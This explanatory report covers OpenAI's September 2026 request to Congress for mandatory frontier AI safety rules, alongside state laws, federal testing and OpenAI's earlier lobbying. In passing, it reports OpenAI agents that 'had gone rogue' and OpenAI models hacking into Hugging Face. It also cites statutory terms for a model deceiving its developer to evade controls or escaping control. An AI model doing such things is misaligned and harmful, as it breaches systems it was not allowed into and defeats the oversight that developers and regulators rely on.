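# OpenAI's September 2026 request to Congress for mandatory AI safety rules

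## The request in brief and the rules that existed in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked the United States Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a post titled *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that Congress should act "before it adjourns", which in practice meant by December. The rules would cover testing, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Shah (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI was worried that AI could accelerate its own development, and that some of the company's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step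 instructions) had gone rogue.

No federal statute on that day set safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. General laws on fraud, computer crime and liability still applied to them. There were also two voluntary federal arrangements, one state law in force and two more state laws due to take effect in 2027. Congress had only proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

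### Federal testing without a federal law

The older of the voluntary arrangements is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests advanced models that companies choose to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes agreements under which OpenAI and its rival Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they left out some frontier developers. CAISI also cannot stop a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes funding this kind of testing as a way to keep expertise in government "without handing it a veto".

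President Trump added a voluntary pre-release review on 2 June 2026, with Executive Order 14409. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot impose duties on private companies unless a statute already gives the government that power. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly the following process. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the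 government choose together. Early access is meant to give operators of critical infrastructure, for example, more time to fix their own weaknesses. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

The order's wording ties the 30 days to the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often treat them as a window before public release. The release to partners would normally come first, so the public might wait longer than a month, or the government might have less time than it would like. The order leaves the other details to the framework that agencies were to write by 1 August.

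The review is also narrower than the phrase "vetting frontier models" suggests. Its threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the review and consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, but CAISI has no named role. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are exempt for now, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August.

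The White House did not publish the framework, so only a small circle could check its details. Officials went through a draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". On the day of OpenAI's request, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text released, and that most open-source developers had not seen it. CBS News confirmed a day later, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the framework, finalised in August, was still not public.

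Although the rules were nominally voluntary, the federal government had power over frontier models and used it twice that summer. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Gao Ya's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高雅, 2026), recounts the episode and quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. Ji regards the result as a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. By then five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it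 was using, and there was no public rule from which a developer could work out when the government would intervene again.

### Three state laws, one of them in force

Lehane's post cites three state laws that OpenAI supports: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

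California's law came first, and its text is the best guide to the template. *California SB 53 September 2025*, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These definitions do not depend on what the model can do, which is one difference from the capability-based regulation that OpenAI was now requesting. The legislature seems to have expected the numbers to become outdated, since a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

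The heaviest duty falls on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees in safety roles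 who report dangers.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The term covers only four kinds of incident. The first three are tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On a plain reading, if a break-in like that injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars, it is reportable only under the deception clause.

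The California attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. A court can therefore enforce a company's published promises, which matters more than the size of the penalty. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue at which the duties begin. But the company writes the promises, and the law gives the state no power to block a model. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

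New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places similar requirements on companies above the same revenue threshold. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but the reporting deadline is 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, two months before OpenAI's request. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact persons, and pay a share of the programme's costs, to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement needs no approval. The framework becomes compulsory a year later, as does a yearly audit by an independent third party, the law's main novelty.

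| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

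### Compliance audits and technical assessments

The Illinois statute requires a compliance audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework and the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's guide, uses the phrase "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could suggest a broader review. The auditor reads the unredacted documents, examines internal controls and reports whether the company has "substantially complied". The safeguards around the auditor are fairly strict. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

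In a technical assessment, an outside body independently examines a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Suppose a company's framework commits it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. A compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the test and respected the result, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit every year. A technical assessor would run its own tests, and might conclude that the company had set the level too high or chosen a test that missed the danger.

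Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves, and that seems right. On technical assessment, however, the law requires only that the framework describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so the company largely decides how much outsiders get to test. OpenAI says it would prefer Congress to mandate technical assessments. Lehane argues that federal policymakers can set consistent standards for who qualifies as an assessor and for access to highly sensitive information.

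### Preemption

A federal law could displace the state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by barring states from regulating a given matter. Even without such a provision, courts set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also set minimum requirements and leave states free to demand more. Two bills with identical safety duties can therefore have very different effects, depending on their preemption provisions.

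The usual argument for preemption is that companies otherwise face a patchwork of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as a patchwork, and Gao reports Lehane's complaint that a patchwork is hard to enforce and uses up resources that companies could spend on safety. The complaint looks overstated for these three laws, which share their main definitions and differ mostly in deadlines and the audit. It is stronger for laws that other states might still pass. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic opposed any federal law that would preempt state safety laws without replacing them with something at least as strong.

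Two of the states had already written a milder alternative into their statutes. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least roughly as strict, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying. Illinois allows the same substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent independent audits. Under these clauses, a company could follow one set of rules without Congress having to override state law. In September 2026 there was no federal statute for either state to accept.

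The White House had instead tried to pressure states through an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it found too burdensome and raised the possibility of using federal funds as leverage against states that enforced them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

### The time left to Congress

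Lehane gave no date for "before it adjourns". The phrase most naturally means the final adjournment of the session, which in an election year usually comes in the second half of December. That was about three months away, but Congress had much less working time than that. Members were due to spend most of October campaigning for the election of 3 November, in which voters would choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. That left some weeks in September and the lame-duck session, the sitting between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

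Lame-duck sessions are short and crowded. Congress typically uses them for bills it cannot easily postpone, especially government funding and the annual defence policy bill. Sponsors of other measures often try to attach their proposals to one of these bills, because a separate bill needs floor time in both chambers. Members who have lost their seats or are retiring still vote.

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, even if one chamber has approved it. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, but it must go through committee again, before members who had not yet been elected when OpenAI made its request.

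## OpenAI's positions on regulation from 2023 to spring 2026

OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules once before. On 16 May 2023, about six months after the company released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government regulation would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. His proposal was stricter than any of the three state laws OpenAI supported in 2026.

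### The licensing proposal of 2023

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check whether it met the required thresholds.

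A licensing system lets a regulator stop a release by withholding approval, whereas under a law like SB 53 the developer can go ahead without permission and the state has to take it to court afterwards. The audits Altman proposed also went beyond the compliance audits that Illinois later required. They were closer to technical assessments, because experts would have compared the model's performance with a safety threshold.

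Later accounts tend to omit that Altman's licensing proposal was limited to future systems. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast, Altman answered that he did not want one for the models of the day. He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and he said that reaching that point might take a long time. He was therefore asking for strict control of systems that nobody was selling yet, which would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. That doesn't show he was insincere, and he wasn't repeating a common industry line. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and was unenthusiastic about a new agency.

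### California's SB 1047

Congress did not create the agency. The first serious attempt to impose binding rules on frontier developers came from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Both chambers of the state legislature passed it at the end of August.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with large fine-tuned versions of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure,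 or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2026, send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

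SB 1047's most demanding provision was a ban on releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would judge the risk itself rather than apply for a licence, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. The bill also imposed a duty of reasonable care, so a court could have found a company's safety protocol too weak even if the company had followed it fully. SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own published promises. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB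 53.

About a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate weapons risks, because they were a matter of national security and federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. He wrote that states would compete with those agencies for the same few specialists. He also thought a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country against China, and he warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. In his view, states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

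Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. His first point seems right. Kwon objected to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks, but he did not say which of those rules a federal law should drop, and he endorsed the intent behind some of them. His warning about departures from California was weaker than his argument about expertise, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, regardless of where its offices were.

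The federal alternative that Kwon described was also much weaker than the California bill. He pointed to voluntary commitments that leading laboratories had made to the White House, and to three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The others would have widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the three would have imposed a safety duty on developers. The California bill contained versions of two of Altman's ideas from 2023, testing before release and independent audits.

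OpenAI was one of many opponents of the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, had organised a letter against it. Legislators had already softened the text in mid-August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. According to Silicon Republic, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, he cited concerns about which models it covered.

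### Preemption in exchange for voluntary testing

OpenAI made its next large proposal after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. In a submission dated 13 March, Lehane (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office under the Commerce Department. He suggested that a redesigned AI Safety Institute might serve as that office.

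Companies that joined would share what they learned about risks and capabilities, and the government could test models at secure federal sites. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

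This would have benefited developers, because a company that joined would have escaped state safety rules and no federal rule would have replaced them. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, made the same observation and saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the suggestion that the government reward companies for joining with a path to contracts.

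Lehane supported the request by citing the 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. The number is less relevant than it looks because the preemption he spelled out applied to rules on frontier model security. The overlapping bills that Meyer gives as an example, in Texas and California, dealt with discrimination by AI, so they would have survived under that wording. Lehane also argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of nearly any domestic safety rule, including the federal rules OpenAI later requested.

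The change in tone since 2023 was deliberate. "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," Lehane said that month in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He complained that state laws treated AI like social media, when OpenAI thought it was more like electricity. The comparison was odd because he wanted states to step back, and state commissions regulate much of the American electricity business.

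### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called a hearing about beating China in AI and opened it by attacking European-style regulation. The committee's official record is *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Asked what would keep America ahead, Altman listed infrastructure, the spirit of entrepreneurship and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, he said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes.

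His most quoted answer came when Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said he thought it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, summarised this too broadly, as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can test a model thoroughly without needing anyone's permission to release it. Altman also told senators that some guardrails would be needed. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, and was content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

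Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed one himself two years earlier. The two positions can be reconciled, because in 2023 he was talking about future systems, while Cruz asked about AI in general and put "heavy handed" into the question. But Altman did not make that distinction in 2025 and went straight on to the harm that restrictions on training data, infrastructure and products could do. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noticed that references to AI safety, which ran throughout Altman's earlier testimony, were largely absent.

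### The fight over SB 53

California legislators tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the ban on risky releases and relied on disclosure. OpenAI later endorsed the law, but its conduct while legislators were debating the bill caused a separate dispute.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53. He also alleged that the company used its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. Goldman (2026) reports both accusations in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* and adds that OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. If OpenAI believed that, it had a reason unrelated to SB 53 to look into Encode. Calvin was a party to the dispute, so his account alone does not establish OpenAI's intent.

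### Leading the Future and Brockman's money

OpenAI's executives were also active in electoral politics through Leading the Future, a super PAC that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Goldman reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the group's biggest donor as of April 2026, and that many considered Lehane a force behind it.

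One of its targets was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Calvin said he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

That phrasing conflates OpenAI's positions with its leaders' political activity. Brockman's donations were his own money and did not commit OpenAI to anything, and a company's president can hold political views that its lobbyists don't share. Lehane's role is harder to separate from the company's because he was in charge of OpenAI's policy work. Even so, the super PAC's campaigns are weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted from a particular bill, and better evidence of how its leaders were likely to treat a politician who wrote one.

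### The policy paper of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 Lehane's global affairs team published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. Most of its proposals were economic, including public wealth funds and a shorter working week, but it also suggested audits, incident reporting and limits on some government uses of AI. Altman compared them to the New Deal.

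Goldman collected reactions from several policy specialists, which were less hostile than the phrase that later became popular. Calvin thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reporting. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, approved of OpenAI putting the ideas on paper but said she had heard nearly all of them at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. She also thought the paper lacked a mechanism for carrying them out.

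The phrase came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes on this scale require enormous political effort and will not emerge on their own as an alternative to regulation. A company can therefore look constructive by discussing them at length while facing no actual rules. He said he would be more impressed if the industry put its political money and lobbying skills behind such an agenda. The charge seems fair for the proposals on wealth funds and a shorter week. It fits the safety suggestions less well, because California already had mandatory incident reporting and a legislature could copy it without remaking the economy.

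### Which rules OpenAI resisted, and where

OpenAI's stated objection to SB 1047 was that states should not regulate frontier models at all. Its later conduct does not fit that objection very well. In 2025, when the White House was sympathetic, OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal scheme. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) endorsed the three state safety laws and supported preempting such laws once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

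The content of the rules better explains OpenAI's positions. The company opposed SB 1047, which would have let a court decide that a release was too dangerous or a safety protocol too weak, and in 2025 Altman rejected requiring government approval. OpenAI came to accept laws that hold a company to a safety framework it writes itself, and by 2026 it also accepted compliance audits. In May, Lehane still said AI companies needed light regulation, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*.

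OpenAI preferred federal action throughout the period, but its requests changed considerably. It sought a licensing agency in 2023, research and testing bodies in 2024, and voluntary cooperation with legal protection in 2025. Politics probably explains some of the change, since a licensing agency would have had little support in 2025 in a Senate committee chaired by Cruz. Unlike the 2023 proposal, which never took effect, none of the bills named here that OpenAI supported between then and spring 2026 would have let a government stop it from releasing a model.

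## The June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal testing of the most capable AI models before their release. Fifteen months earlier it had offered only voluntary cooperation. The proposal is in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page paper that OpenAI calls a blueprint. The paper is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, and OpenAI announced it on its website the next day. In September Lehane cited it as the path to the law he wanted from Congress.

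The blueprint has three parts: a national safety law based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a government-wide programme to make society more resilient to AI risks. OpenAI kept to Altman's 2025 position that developers should not need government approval to release a model.

### Seven duties for developers

The first part rests on what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar AI laws first and Congress then turns them into a national law. About two weeks earlier, in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane had described a version that didn't need Congress. Large states would copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. He modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which Congress never replaced with a federal one. In June OpenAI asked Congress to take the last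 step, and listed seven duties as the minimum for a federal law. Companies would have to:

1. evaluate their models for severe risks, apply appropriate safeguards, and explain why any remaining risk is under control;
2. publish a safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
3. hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (large developers only);
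4. report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including dangerous behaviour and unauthorised access to a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters;
5. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders;
6. refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious safety concerns to managers or regulators;
7. face enforceable consequences if they fail in their transparency, reporting or safety duties.

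The severe risks are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Misalignment means that a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or set limits. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems drive the development of successive, more capable systems.

Much of the list comes from the California and Illinois statutes, but the duty to report incidents differs from California's. It is broader because theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody got hurt. It is also narrower because it covers only deployed models, so an accident with a model still in training or testing would seem to fall outside it. By September Lehane wanted developers to notify any other organisation whose systems a model broke into during development or evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI had come to see the June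 wording as too narrow.

On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision markup of OpenAI's paper under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no agreed definition of a reportable incident. The task looks easier where states have already defined the terms, and Khan accepts that Congress could copy California's definitions, but no measure of recursive self-improvement exists for it to copy.

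Khan also worries that the developer controls the published documents. It writes the framework and the report and decides what to redact, while the auditor tests compliance with the developer's own framework, so no outsider would check whether the report was complete. That may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI wants the auditor to check compliance with "frontier safety requirements" in general, and Congress could make complete reporting one of them. Khan proposes filing an unredacted copy with a regulator, which would help either way. Because the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, Khan also suggests rotating auditors or letting someone else select them.

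OpenAI proposed no figures for penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that million-dollar fines are far too small, and that even billion-dollar fines might not be enough unless the government can also force a company to comply. He otherwise thought OpenAI's blueprint was well above expectations.

OpenAI had changed its position on liability since 2025, when it asked for protection for companies that cooperated with the government. It now wrote that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower ones. Khan points out that Congress would still have to choose a standard of care, decide who can sue, and settle whether following the federal rules is a complete defence or only evidence that the company took care.

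### Testing without a veto

Before any compulsory testing, the government would have to build up CAISI. OpenAI wants Congress to make it a permanent institution with its own legal authority and budget. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI would get flexible hiring rules like those of the federal CHIPS semiconductor programme, staff and data from the national security agencies, and access to classified computers.

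Khan estimates that a House draft then in circulation implied about $100 million a year for this. The main difficulty would be competing with AI companies for experts. Computing power would be less of a problem, because testing a model takes much less of it than training one. Faster hiring would not close the pay gap. Many recruits would also come from the laboratories whose models they would be testing, and OpenAI proposed no recusal rules or cooling-off periods for them.

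Testing would become compulsory once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI did not specify who would decide this, so if a law copied the wording, years could pass before anyone had to submit a model. Once testing was compulsory, developers would have to submit any model in the most capable class before releasing it to the public. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with them in place. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

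CAISI would then recommend mitigations, but the developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to go ahead with the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

A statute would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not say how long the period should be or when it would start. The undefined start matters because a developer might hand over a model late or with parts of the documentation missing, and "other constraints" could be read to cover the resulting delay.

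Khan observes that under this rule, the requirement is weakest when CAISI is overloaded. Khan would either match the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or give it a limited extension when it runs late. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting some deadline, since an underfunded agency could otherwise delay a product indefinitely. But a short, fixed extension would mostly address that concern while preventing the model from being released untested just because the agency was busy.

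OpenAI gave several reasons for withholding a veto. In the blueprint, it argued that evaluation needs many sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wanted to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive versions and learning from their use. In Politico's *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026), Lehane added that it was too early to discuss government approval before a robust evaluation system existed. That argument is reasonable in 2026 but would be weak by, say, 2030. The blueprint leaves room for CAISI to take on new responsibilities later.

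OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the rules. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, noted that federal requirements could hurt profits if they slowed releases or forced companies to change their products. OpenAI was then preparing to file for a stock market listing.

The design fits awkwardly with OpenAI's principle that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, because each developer would still decide whether to release its next model after hearing CAISI's advice. The design and the principle are compatible if Congress uses CAISI's findings to set the pace through legislation, but Congress would then have to act quickly whenever CAISI reported something alarming. Anthropic proposed a different framework eight days later. According to Khan, it was modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or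 reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should do the testing. Lehane told Politico that CAISI, which Trump's order gave no named role, already worked with the companies. He also wanted criteria that would let a developer know when a model had crossed the capability threshold. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought testing should be civilian and mostly unclassified to keep evaluation from turning into licensing.

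A civilian tester's advantage depends partly on how much it can publish. In a June 2026 letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, brought up reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint puts the duty to disclose on the developer, so if CAISI published nothing, the public would have to rely on the tested company's account of its own results.

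### A release against CAISI's advice

Suppose a developer submits a new model, and CAISI finds that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. CAISI recommends fixing the weakness before release. The developer thinks the finding is exaggerated and releases the model on schedule.

Under the blueprint, the company would have to publish the finding and its response, and explain why it considers the remaining risk under control. If the company had promised in its safety framework to hold back such a model, the annual auditor could report a breach. Employees who thought the release was reckless would be legally protected if they told a regulator. If someone later used the model in an attack, the company could be liable for the harm.

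It is less clear whether the release itself would break the law. OpenAI wants companies to apply "appropriate safeguards" and to face enforceable consequences for failing to meet their safety obligations, so a regulator could argue that this company had violated its duties. But OpenAI did not say who would judge what is appropriate, who would enforce the rules or what the penalties would be. It also did not address whether a court could treat CAISI's finding as evidence. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed the same gap when the paper came out.

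OpenAI did not specify whether the disclosure duty requires the company to publish the finding before the release or lets it wait. The company also has a good reason to redact part of the finding, since a full description of the trick would help attackers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or for the company's convenience.

Federal agencies could meanwhile keep using the model. OpenAI wants them to stop running frontier systems that have not "undergone" a recognised safety evaluation, and this one has. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) describes the rule as a ban on systems that have not passed an evaluation, which would give CAISI's verdict much more force, but OpenAI's wording does not require a pass. Under the deadline rule, if CAISI ran out of time and the developer released an untested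 model, agencies could not use it until it had gone through a recognised evaluation, yet they could immediately use a model that had been evaluated and found to have a serious weakness.

Khan considers it workable for most risks to combine publicity before a release with liability afterward. This approach is weakest for catastrophic risks, because disclosure does not prevent a release and a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst, made a related point to CSO Online, calling the proposal "an evidence-producing regime rather than an accountability-producing one".

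Mowshowitz was less troubled by the missing veto. He expected that if a test result were alarming enough, national security officials would step in, with or without specific authority, and the major laboratories would cooperate. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which gave his view some support. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

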